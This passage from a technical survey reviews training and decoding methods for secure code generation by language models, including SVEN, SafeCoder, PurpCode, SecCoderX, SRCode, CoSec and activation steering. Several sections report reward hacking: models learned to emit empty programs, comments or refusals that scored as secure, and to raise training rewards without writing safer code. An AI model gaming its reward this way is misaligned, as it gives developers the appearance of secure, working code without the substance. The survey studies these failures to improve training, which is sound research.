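No dataset covers every type of flaw, so it matters whether training on some types also helps a model avoid others. Results for the older methods are mostly weak. SVEN raised CodeGen's share of secure programs from 53.4% to 77.1% on four types missing from its training data, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 others. With SafeCoder, the share on unseen types rose from 57.7% to 67.4% for Mistral 7B, stayed about the same for CodeLlama and Phi-2, and fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B, which had gained 29 points on the types it had seen.

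A fall in the total number of vulnerable programs can hide an increase in some types of flaw. On C and C++ prompts from the original Copilot study, HexaCoder reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 79 to 30, but the number with flaws outside its 11 target types rose from 13 to 22. This increase did not recur on CodeLMSec, so it may be specific to the Copilot study's prompts.

LPO did much better. Saqib and colleagues removed from DiSCo every CWE type that appears in SecurityEval or in another test set, LLMSecEval, and used LPO to train StarCoder2 on the rest. The model's insecure share on SecurityEval was 16.6%, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset and 56.3% without this training. The corresponding figures on LLMSecEval were 18.5%, 12.6% and 65.8%.

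The breadth of DiSCo probably explains part of this. CWE types overlap, so removing one can leave examples of almost the same flaw in the data under a different number. A hard-coded password, for example, can be CWE-259 or CWE-798. The habit of explaining possible flaws before writing code could also carry over to new types. Some of the gain may be an artefact, since CodeQL and Bandit guided the revision of the training data and also graded the answers.

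## Reinforcement learning with security rewards

Training on matched pairs requires a secure and an insecure version of each program. Reinforcement learning requires only coding requests and an automatic scorer, because the model writes its own programs during training. But the scorer has to be accurate, because training can raise the score without making the code safer.

### One training step

Many recent methods use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A step starts with a prompt, such as the request for a function that looks up a user by name. The model writes several programs for it, and functional tests and a security checker score each one. The algorithm then compares each program's reward with the group's average:

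A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward of program i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the program's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in a program if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A limit on how far one step can move the probabilities keeps training stable.

The reward usually combines function and security:

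R = αR_func + βR_sec

R_func is the share of functional tests that the program passes. R_sec is 1 if the checker finds no flaws and 0 otherwise. The weights α and β add up to 1.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the model writes four programs. One uses a placeholder in the query and scores 1. Two build the query by joining strings, which works but is insecure, so they score 0.5 each. The fourth contains only a comment. It passes no tests but has no security flaws, so it also scores 0.5. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217. The first program therefore gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the training step makes placeholders more likely.

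If all four programs had joined strings, their rewards would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. Researchers therefore look for prompts that produce mixed results.

### When a useless program wins

Now suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.7, and three of the four programs join strings while the fourth is again only a comment. The three working programs each score 0.3, and the comment scores 0.7. The comment now has the advantage of 1.73, so training teaches the model to answer with comments.

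If function gets more than half the weight, an insecure program can outscore the comment, but only by passing most of its tests. With α at 0.6, an insecure program that passes half its tests scores 0.3, and the comment scores 0.4.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model rewarded only for code quality, as judged by a static analyser, learned to write empty programs and comments. The paper's final method, REAL, adds unit tests to the reward and gives −1 to any program that does not run. On a set of Python security tasks, REAL beat the other methods tested for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, although ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better at 0.5 billion. The same analyser supplied both the reward and the security grade, so these results probably overstate how well REAL works.

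Functional tests cause a different problem when the model is weak. If it almost never passes a test, nearly every program gets the same functional score of zero. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, found that about a quarter of failed programs in their benchmark printed nothing, often because of a missing print statement. They gave partial credit for progress towards a working program:

| Stage reached | R_func |
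| --- | --- |
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses as Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 · k/T |

Bandit supplied the security term, R_sec, which had a weight of β = 0.4, and the functional term had a weight of α = 0.6. Partial credit again allows a useless program to score well. A program that prints a zero and stops scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, while one that passes every test but has findings serious enough to reduce R_sec to zero scores 0.6.

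Sijwali and Saha trained a DeepSeek-Coder model with 1.3 billion parameters on programming-competition problems. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares rewards with a second network's predictions instead of a group average. They tested each version on 20 prompts.

| Training | Valid syntax | Passed at least one test | Clean under Bandit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
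| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Simple PPO | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO, fresh start | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO with partial credit, continued from simple PPO | 60% | 5% | 100% |

The 5% is one program. Bandit found no problems in any program, but depending on the version, 40% to 85% of the programs were not valid Python, and Bandit can't check a program it can't parse. Competition problems also leave little to attack, since they mostly involve reading numbers and printing an answer. The three versions that passed no tests still had an average reward of 0.40, exactly what the security term contributes alone, so this average must leave out the partial credit.

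The same thing happened with larger models that Sijwali and Saha tested before training. StarCoder2-7B's code was clean most often, 99.7% of the time, but the model solved 1.3% of the problems. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 14.3%, and its code was clean 96.3% of the time. They present their work as a pilot and acknowledge that the security term did not distinguish between the trained versions.

### PurpCode

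*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model security rules before rewarding it for following them. In the first stage, the model answers coding requests with the relevant rules in its prompt and reasons about them before it writes code. For a request to load a YAML file, the model should mention improper input validation (CWE-20) in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. The researchers keep the answers that pass automatic checks and fine-tune the model on them. In the second stage, they train the model with GRPO.

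The requests are based on real and synthetic vulnerable code. Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru confirmed flaws in 7,288 of 91,974 candidate programs, covering 90 CWE types. A language model then wrote requests likely to lead to similar code. Some only describe what the program should do. Others, unlike ordinary requests, require a dangerous method, such as running a command through `os.system`.

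PurpCode's model also learned to answer without code, because such answers always counted as "secure". Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward of 1 only to answers containing code in which CodeGuru found no flaw. A refusal without code received 0.8 and vulnerable code received 0. This scheme still favours refusal when the model fails to write secure code. For example, in a group of seven vulnerable programs and one refusal, the refusal has the highest reward.

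Other training tasks work against this, including basic security questions and programming problems with functional tests. But the reward on the secure-coding prompts does not depend on whether the code works. SafeCoder training had already reduced the functional correctness of a model's code on tasks of this kind.

Tests by another group suggest that PurpCode's security training also made its code less functional. Wu and colleagues found that 76.5% of the 14-billion-parameter version's programs on CyberSecEval were safe, compared with 61.3% for GPT-4.1. But its Effective Safety Rate, which also takes into account whether the code works, averaged 32.0% over two benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an ordinary coding model of the same size. PurpCode's security training covered only Python, while these benchmarks use five languages, so part of the gap may come from the other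 four.

### A trained judge as the reward

Static analysers are slow, cover a limited range of flaws and often need a complete program. For their method SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues therefore trained a language model to judge code during reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on about 37,000 labelled samples with explanations by GPT-4.1. They then trained the judge with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

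On four collections of labelled code, the judge flagged 81% of the vulnerable samples, and 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Its F1 score, 0.679, was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's 0.663 and well above the untrained model's 0.577. About two in five of its flags were wrong, which is a high error rate for a source of rewards because each wrong flag penalises a secure program.

The judge can also reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning, since its own training rewarded only the verdict. The paper showcases a function from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, that is labeled as able to write outside its allotted memory. The judge correctly calls the function vulnerable, but explains that it writes to memory before checking the index, when the printed code checks the index first.

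To get prompts, Wu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro vulnerable code and asked it to come up with projects where similar code might appear, then write coding tasks for them. This produced 24,000 tasks in five languages, covering 24 CWE types. They instructed Gemini not to hint at the flaw, but one printed example includes a security requirement to keep a file path inside the workspace.

Writing tests for so many tasks would have been expensive. Instead, the reward compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training:

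R = r_format + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast)

- r_format is 1 if the code is in the requested format.
- r_vul is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one.
- r_len is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
- r_ast measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the two programs' structures are, ignoring names.

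A secure program of similar length with a structural similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6, or 7.6. The unchanged insecure program scores 2. An empty program in the right format scores −3, so this reward solves the problem of useless programs without running any code. But a program can closely resemble the original and still not work, and if the original was broken, the reward favours keeping it broken.

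The table gives the average Effective Safety Rate on CyberSecEval and CWEval, with two earlier training methods for comparison.

| Model | Untrained | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX was the only method that improved on the untrained models. The reported gain of about 10% is relative, and the absolute gain is two to three and a half points. On CWEval alone, which uses real tests to check whether the code works, the rate rose by 3.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.4 for the larger Qwen model, and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama. With 119 tasks, 1.4 points is less than two tasks.

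### Rewards for individual tokens

A single reward for a whole program says nothing about which lines earned it. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, address this with a method called SRCode. A much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a protection, such as a check that an index is within bounds. The reward for token t is

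r_t = r_orig,t + 0.2 · s_t − p/L

Here r_orig,t is the ordinary reward from a separate reward model, and s_t is 1 if the teacher marked the token and 0 if not. The penalty p is zero for a program without flaws and grows with the number and severity of flaws. SRCode spreads the penalty evenly over the program's L tokens, because a vulnerability is often something missing and so can't be traced to a particular token.

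The bonuses can outweigh the penalty p. The experiments capped negative rewards at 0.2. If that cap applies to p, the bonuses for two marked tokens exceed the penalty for a vulnerable program.

The training data came from real vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. DeepSeek-R1 repaired the code, and the researchers checked the repairs with CodeQL and inspected a sample by hand. The dataset has 2,500 tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning first trains the model to detect and repair flaws, and PPO with the token rewards then trains it to write new code. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

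| Training | Works and secure, CWEval (C and C++) | Secure, CodeLMSec | Secure, CyberSecEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| PPO without token rewards | 26.9% | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

PPO without token rewards made the fine-tuned model worse on all three benchmarks. When applied without fine-tuning first, it raised both of the original model's security rates but lowered its joint pass rate.

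In one CWEval task, a function must read an item's position from a string and return −1 if the position is invalid. After PPO without token rewards, the model wrote code that checked the position correctly but shut down the entire program if it was invalid, so a user could crash the program with one bad value. After PPO with token rewards, the model's code returned −1 instead.

SRCode also beat SafeCoder and DiSCo, the dataset behind Localized Preference Optimization, in almost every comparison, and its scores on general programming problems stayed level or rose slightly. The evidence for the token rewards is weaker than the table suggests. Nearly all the CWEval scores for C and C++ are multiples of 1/52, which would fit one program per model for each of 52 tasks, although the paper describes 64 samples per task. If each model wrote only one program per task, full training raised the score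 by five tasks and PPO alone lowered it by one. Removing the token rewards also removes the teacher, a model almost 70 times as large as the one being trained, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of marking tokens from the benefit of the teacher's feedback.

### Training coding agents

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 35B, an open-weight model, as an agent that works on whole applications and existing projects. They used AutoBaxBench, a set of 560 web backend tasks with machine-written exploits, and PatchEval-Gen, a set of 200 feature requests built from real vulnerability fixes in the same way as SusVibes. They removed any task that also appears in SusVibes and held back 520 of the 760 for validation.

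The agent first learned from successful runs by stronger models. It also practised, as separate tasks, working out which security requirements a feature request leaves unstated and writing security tests. It was then trained with GRPO, making eight attempts per task. An attempt scored −1 if it changed nothing, −0.75 if the change could not be applied, −0.5 if it failed both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests, and 1 if it passed both. Training skipped tasks on which all eight attempts scored the same or none scored above zero.

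The table gives joint pass rates. The last two columns cover only tasks with CWE types absent from the training data.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen | AutoBaxBench | SusVibes, new flaw types | BaxBench, new flaw types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.3% | 18.5% | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.7% | 32.2% | 12.8% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 14.0% | 33.9% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then hints | 15.3% | 32.9% | 19.2% | 13.6% |

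Most of the improvement on AutoBaxBench came from fine-tuning, and GRPO added less than two points. On PatchEval-Gen, the trained agent was hardly better than the untrained one. GRPO helped most clearly on new flaw types in BaxBench. The 15.4% in the SusVibes column is 12 of 78 tasks, up from six before training.

The result on existing projects was probably weak because the agent seldom succeeded there. About 30% of its training attempts on AutoBaxBench earned the top reward, but only 15% did on PatchEval-Gen. The alternative method in the last row of the table does not depend on success. A copy of the model receives a hint about the flaw and predicts each next token of the agent's attempt. Training then moves the probabilities that the agent assigns without the hint towards those predictions.

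Security training did not make the agent worse at general bug fixing. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real projects, the agent solved 60.9% of the tasks before training, 65.0% after fine-tuning and 63.4% after GRPO.

### Higher rewards without safer code

Functional tests can rule out an empty program, but not working code that merely avoids the detector. For example, if CodeQL supplied the security reward, a model would earn the full reward for moving a domain name into a variable, as in Peng and colleagues' redirect example, and training would reinforce that change.

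Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested how far different rewards can be trusted. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO. Half the reward always came from unit tests, and the other half came from one of these sources or an average of two:

- REAL's static analyser.
- SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code for security.
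- FALCON, their own method, in which a language model writes scripts that attack the program. Fixed rules then look for evidence of harm in a record of what happened, such as a planted secret in the output.

The table shows joint pass rates on 164 tasks that were not part of training. The grades come from the benchmark's own functional and security tests, which were not used in any reward.

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
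| --- | --- | --- |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. When the smaller model was trained with REAL or SecCodePRM, the reward kept rising while the joint pass rate on new tasks fell. Averaging the REAL and SecCodePRM rewards did not help, but adding FALCON to either one did.

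Le and colleagues interpret the fall as reward overoptimization, in which a model gets better at scoring well on an imperfect measure and worse at the real task. Another possible cause is repetition, since training went through the same 655 tasks 50 times, but repetition alone does not explain why the choice of reward made such a difference. The joint score also does not show whether the model's code became less secure, less functional or both, so the result does not directly prove that the model learned to evade the detectors.

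FALCON gives the full security reward unless an attack visibly succeeds, so it doesn't penalize flaws that no attack script reaches. The researchers wrote the attacks once, before training, to save time, and they acknowledge that a model might adapt to a fixed set. FALCON may also have scored higher because its training reward, like the final tests, depends on running the code.

The alternatives have large blind spots. On CWEval, Le and colleagues found that CodeQL missed 66% of the insecure cases and flagged 18% of the secure ones. That miss rate matches what Firouzi and Ghafari measured on different programs. A language model that judges source code can also mislead, even when the model writing the code isn't being trained. When GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly revised its programs to satisfy such a judge, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 percentage points, but the true joint pass rate did not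 change.

### Cost

A reward has to be quick to compute because training uses it so often. SecCoderX has 24,000 prompts and uses ten programs for each, with five passes through the data, so it may have to compute the reward up to 1.2 million times. Starting CodeGuru separately for every program made PurpCode's training unacceptably slow. Liu and colleagues instead combined many programs as if they were one project, so CodeGuru could check thousands in under a minute.

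Reading the results of an attack can cost less than reading code. In Le and colleagues' tests, judging source code with GPT-5.2 cost about 14 times as much as FALCON's verification with the same model, because FALCON's fixed rules settled most cases without the model. That comparison leaves out the cost of writing and running the attacks. Training a small model can take little compute. SRCode's training and evaluation took about 60 GPU-hours in total, although the large teacher model also had to read every program.

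### Frontier models

These experiments used models with at most 35 billion parameters, and they do not explain why the leading commercial models became better at secure coding during 2026. Security rewards, cleaner training data, longer reasoning and greater general skill could each have contributed, but the causes are unknown because benchmark scores for finished models cannot separate their effects. A developer could test the effect of security rewards by training the same model with and without them and publishing both sets of results.

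## Steering the choice of tokens during generation

Unlike fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the methods in this section do not change a model's weights. They act during generation, mostly when decoding turns probabilities into text.

### From probabilities to text

Suppose a model has written `WHERE name = ` in the function that looks up a user. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, which leads to the insecure version, and 0.3 to a question mark, which leads to the secure one. It gives 0.1 to an opening brace, which starts another insecure way of inserting the name. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes the insecure version every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three programs in ten contain the secure version.

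Temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw:

P_T(y) = P(y)^(1/T) / Σ P(y′)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the question mark's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and at T = 2 it rises to 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A higher temperature helps in this example only because the model prefers an insecure token. If the question mark had started at 0.6 and the quotation mark at 0.3, raising T to 2 would have lowered the question mark's probability to 0.47.

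Beam search keeps several unfinished programs, called beams, extends each one, and retains those with the highest overall probability. Suppose the best continuation after the quotation mark has a probability of 0.4, and the best one after the question mark 0.9. The two beams then score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so beam search selects the placeholder, although greedy decoding would not. Fu and colleagues found that the choice of decoding method significantly affects how secure a model's code is.

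### Does temperature matter?

In IOActive's temperature test, Flood ran 20 models at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Each model's security score varied across them, by amounts ranging from 0.4 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 3.1 points (Qwen 3 Coder 30B). Seventeen of the 20 scored higher at 1.0 than at 0, but the average gain was only 0.6 points. The report also lists a best temperature for each model, but this list contradicts its main results. The best temperature listed for GPT-5.2 is 0, which is one of that model's two worst settings in the main table.

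Random variation between runs made a larger difference than temperature. When Flood ran each model five times at temperature 1.0, the best and worst runs differed by 6.65 points on average. In 13.8% of tests, a model went from fully secure in one run to fully vulnerable in another. For example, attackers can exploit an XML parser that loads outside files, and a model might turn that feature off in one run but leave it on in the next.

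Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a far larger effect in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*. They tested eight older open models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on 81 prompts. When the temperature was raised from 0 to 1, the share of programs that compiled and had no detected flaw rose by an average of 34 percentage points in the models without security training. In the largest model, CodeGen2 16B, the share rose from 36% to 80%. They attribute the increase to sampling sometimes producing rarer, safer patterns, whereas greedy decoding (temperature 0) repeats the most common patterns in the training data.

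The size of this effect is open to doubt. For CodeGen2 16B, the six temperature settings average 62%, but the paper gives 67% for the same settings combined. The paper also counts programs that do not compile as failures, and only about half of the code from CodeGen 6B compiled. Lee and colleagues say that the effect persists when they control for compilation. But *CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested what appears to be the same CodeGen model and counted only distinct programs that compiled. The model's share of secure programs rose only from 66.6% at temperature 0.1 to 69.3% at 0.8. For StarCoderBase 1B, the share fell from 73.1% to 64.1%.

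Higher temperatures can also break code. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the chance that at least one of ten programs would both work and be secure on CWEval. All six unmodified models did worst at the highest temperature, 1.0, although a test that allows ten attempts should reward variety. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B and found that it changed the vulnerability rates, but vaguer prompts led to more vulnerabilities at every setting.

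### Required and forbidden phrases

Constrained decoding makes a model include or avoid particular pieces of code. Fu and colleagues proposed it for secure code in 2024 and tested it on CodeGuard+, whose prompts cover 34 CWE types in C, C++ and Python. For each prompt, a person writes phrases that the program must contain and phrases it must not. For `find_user`, a developer could require `name = ?` and forbid `name = '`.

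The decoder enforces a ban on a phrase by setting the probability of any token that would complete it to zero. After `name = `, the quotation mark becomes impossible, and the question mark's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.75. The brace's probability also rises, from 0.1 to 0.25, because the ban covers only one way of writing the flaw.

A required phrase is harder to enforce because it might belong almost anywhere in the program. Constrained beam sampling handles this in three steps, which it repeats for each token:

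1. It extends every beam with tokens drawn at random from the model's probabilities.
2. It also tries the next token of the required phrase, even if the model considers that token unlikely.
3. It groups the resulting beams by how much of the required code they contain and keeps the best from each group. Without the groups, beams that had started an unlikely phrase would lose to more probable ones that had not.

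On CodeGuard+, constrained decoding improved the joint pass rate more than SVEN's learned prefix did, and it needed no training data. Fu and colleagues also report that models using the method outperformed GPT-4. However, the comparison favours constrained decoding, because the researchers kept only programs that met the constraints, with up to 100 tries per prompt, and because whoever wrote the phrases knew which flaw the test checked for. The result is therefore closer to the effect of a hint naming the flaw than to default security.

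The method also works only for tasks that somebody has foreseen, because people must write its phrases by hand. Fu and colleagues suggested that future work could extract constraints automatically. CoSec needs no handwritten phrases because it learns from examples of secure code.

### A small model that guides a large one

CoSec runs two models side by side. The large one is the model that the user wants to make safer. The small one comes from the same family, so that both divide text into the same tokens, and Li and colleagues fine-tune it on SVEN's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. At each step, the small model draws a candidate token x̃ from its own probabilities, S. CoSec accepts the candidate if

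a < min(1, B(x̃) / S(x̃))

where B is the large model's probability and a is a threshold, normally 0.3. If the candidate fails, the large model draws a token from its own probabilities instead. CoSec therefore does not blend the two sets of probabilities. It takes each token from one model or the other.

Here is the rule applied to the three tokens from the SQL example:

| Next token | Large model (B) | Small model (S) | B/S | Accepted if drawn? |
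| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation mark | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | Yes |
| Question mark | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Opening brace | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | Yes |

CoSec accepts whatever the small model draws, so the chance of a placeholder rises from 30% to 85%. If the large model instead gives the question mark only 0.20 and the quotation mark 0.70, the ratio for the question mark drops to 0.24 and CoSec rejects it. The placeholder can then appear only if the small model proposes it, CoSec rejects it and the large model draws it anyway, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The secure version is therefore slightly less likely than it would be without CoSec, when its probability is 0.20.

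Li and colleagues tested six models. The table gives results at temperature 0.4. The secure share covers distinct programs that compile, and the last column shows HumanEval scores.

| Large model | Small model | Secure share, before → after | First answers correct, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 350M | 55.4% → 67.1% | 6.4% → 5.5% |
| CodeGen 2.7B | CodeGen 350M | 56.0% → 66.1% | 12.9% → 10.1% |
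| CodeGen 6.1B | CodeGen 350M | 68.2% → 72.9% | 17.7% → 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 68.9% → 79.6% | 27.9% → 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 71.7% → 74.9% | 43.7% → 38.5% |
| StarCoderBase 1B | StarCoderBase 1B | 63.7% → 73.3% | 0.7% → 0.9% |

The paper's headline improvements of 5% to 37% are relative, so they look larger than the gains in percentage points. The paper also says the method preserves function, but CodeGen 6.1B gave about a quarter fewer correct first answers when guided, and its security improved by less than five points. In three of the six pairs, the "small" model was as large as the one it guided, so a user could have run the fine-tuned model alone.

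Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered CodeGen 2.7B's secure share from 75.9% to 60.4% but improved functional correctness. Results were uneven on flaw types missing from the small model's training. CodeGen 2.7B's secure share rose from 37% to 76% for hard-coded credentials but fell from 70% to 48% for incorrect permissions. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) argues that CoSec can only be as good as its small auxiliary model.

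Hu and colleagues identified a more basic problem with the rule. The ratio B/S grows as S shrinks, so CoSec is more likely to accept a token when the small model gives it a lower probability. If the small model draws a token it gave a probability of 0.001, and the large model gave that token 0.0005, the ratio is 0.5 and CoSec accepts the token even though both probabilities are very low. This does the most damage when both models are uncertain, as they may be with an unfamiliar type of security flaw.

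Their method, CoGATE, consults the small model only when it is confident. One version requires its most probable token to exceed a threshold, τ:

max S(x) > τ

Another version measures how evenly the small model spreads its probability over all tokens. In tests with StarCoder 7B, a threshold of 0.1 let the small model influence token choices where it did more harm than good, values of 0.5 to 0.7 worked best, and above 0.9 the small model had almost no influence. The gate does not help in the second SQL case, where the small model is confident and CoSec's ratio test still rejects the secure token.

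On CWEval, the version that measures spread raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's joint pass rate on first answers from 13.6% to 19.8%, compared with 16.4% for CoSec+, an improved version of CoSec. For the other five models, the gain over CoSec+ was between 0.4 and 1.4 points. All these rates are strangely low, given that Peng and colleagues measured 26.5% on the same benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model. Hu and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, which may have cut off many programs. They also chose the gate's threshold on a separate portion of CWEval, so it may suit that benchmark better than others.

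### Shifting the model's activations

Activation steering acts earlier than decoding, on the numbers a model computes before it arrives at probabilities. It builds on the evidence that models represent security internally. Wendlinger and colleagues call their version SCS-Code. At one layer, l, it changes the activations a_l for each token to

a_l + α · v

where v is a direction associated with secure code and α sets how strong the push is. To find v, the researchers showed a model pairs of secure and insecure snippets as a multiple-choice question. They appended each answer, "(A)" or "(B)", in turn and recorded the activations at that token. The average difference between the secure and insecure answers gives v. About 50 pairs were enough for the direction to settle, compared with the hundreds of pairs in SVEN's training data.

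In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to complete a web application that stores share orders in a database. It joined the username and order details into the SQL text when v was subtracted, but used placeholders when v was added.

Wendlinger and colleagues worked with six open models of 7 to 16 billion parameters. They used a direction learned from Python in all their steering tests. For five of the models, they report cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.95 between the Python and C++ directions (1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one). The similarity between Python and Java ranged from 0.58 to 0.88, so a single direction may suit some languages better than others. They used one general direction for every kind of flaw, although they found that the models also distinguish between types of flaw, such as memory errors and poor input validation.

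The researchers also looked for a direction associated with working code by planting bugs in correct programs. Its similarity to the security direction ranged from 0.02 to 0.44. Steering towards security therefore does little or nothing to steer the model towards working code, and steering too strongly could damage the program in other ways. The paper reports that SCS-Code beat earlier methods on several benchmarks without making the code less functional. Its security grades on CodeGuard+ come from two static analysers.

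Other methods find or apply the correction differently. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* combines several corrections and reports raising the secure share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code by 8.9% and first-answer correctness on HumanEval by 2.1%. *DeepGuard* (2026) combines activations from several layers, because the final layer alone may miss useful signals. It also requires training on matched pairs, so it is partly a fine-tuning method. Its tests covered five models, mainly on single functions in Python, C and C++. It improved security on some flaw types that were not in its training data.

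*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) focuses on the safe use of cryptographic functions. It derives its correction from controlled edits to calls to these functions, and notes that it is unclear how well steering carries over from one type of vulnerability to another. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) warns that reversing the sign of the steering direction would, in principle, push a model towards more vulnerable code.

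With all these methods, the model generates tokens in order and can't change earlier code, even if it later detects a mistake. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) proposes letting the model revise that code within the same output stream, without an external analyser or a separate repair agent.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Knowledge of the flaw | Extra computation |
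| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | A setting | None | None |
| Constrained beam sampling | Token probabilities at every step | Exact phrases for the task | Several beams, sometimes many tries |
| CoSec and CoGATE | Token probabilities and a small model with the same tokens | Training examples for the small model | A second model at every step |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Pairs of secure and insecure code | Almost none during generation |

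Li and colleagues present CoSec as suitable for commercial models whose weights are secret. To use it with such a model, the service must return the large model's probability for whichever token the small model proposes, and let CoSec choose the next token. A service that returns only finished text cannot support this. Li and colleagues tested CoSec only on open models. Activation steering needs even deeper access to the model, so in practice either the provider has to apply it or the user has to run an open model.

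CoSec's extra model slows generation. CodeGen 6.1B took 1.25 seconds to generate 20 tokens with CoSec and 1.06 seconds without it, an increase of about 18%. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the increase was about 27%. Activation steering hardly slows the model down, because it only adds one list of numbers to another.

### Protections that depend on several files

Fu and colleagues point out that nobody can judge the security of a program that is only partly written. In a larger project, even a finished file may not be enough. Consider a web application in which one file connects addresses to functions and another lists the addresses that visitors can open without logging in:

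```python
# routes.py
app.add_route("/log", show_log)

# access.py
PUBLIC_PATHS = ["/login", "/log"]
```

The line in `routes.py` contains no dangerous function or suspicious string. It exposes the log to everyone if the list in `access.py` includes `/log`, and is safe otherwise. A rule about the tokens in `routes.py` cannot distinguish these cases. A required phrase could force a login check into every route, but then nobody could open the login page.

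CoSec's small model was trained on single functions, so it had little training in connecting a route with a list elsewhere. Activation steering may make a model more likely to add a check, but it does not provide the contents of a file that is missing from the model's context. Putting `access.py` into the prompt would help if the model then worked out how the two files interact, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in the Home Assistant task.

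Security also depends on the order in which the code is written. A model might write `routes.py` while `/log` is still private, and a programmer might add `/log` to the public list a month later. The application would then become insecure even though none of the tokens the decoder chose had changed.

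## Comparing the methods on the same tests

The developers of these methods mostly chose their own tasks, models and checkers. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* that this makes the reported gains impossible to compare. A fair comparison requires running several methods on the same tasks and checking whether each program both works and is secure.

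Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) compared the methods on more than 2,000 tasks in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. The final version, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, appeared in 2026 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. It found that the methods often made code look safer by breaking its functionality.

### Four methods, seven models and three analysers

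Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding (which they call CodeGuard+, after its benchmark) and PromSec. PromSec is a repair loop in which Bandit looks for flaws in the model's code, a second neural network repairs the code, and the model turns the repaired code into a new prompt for the next attempt.

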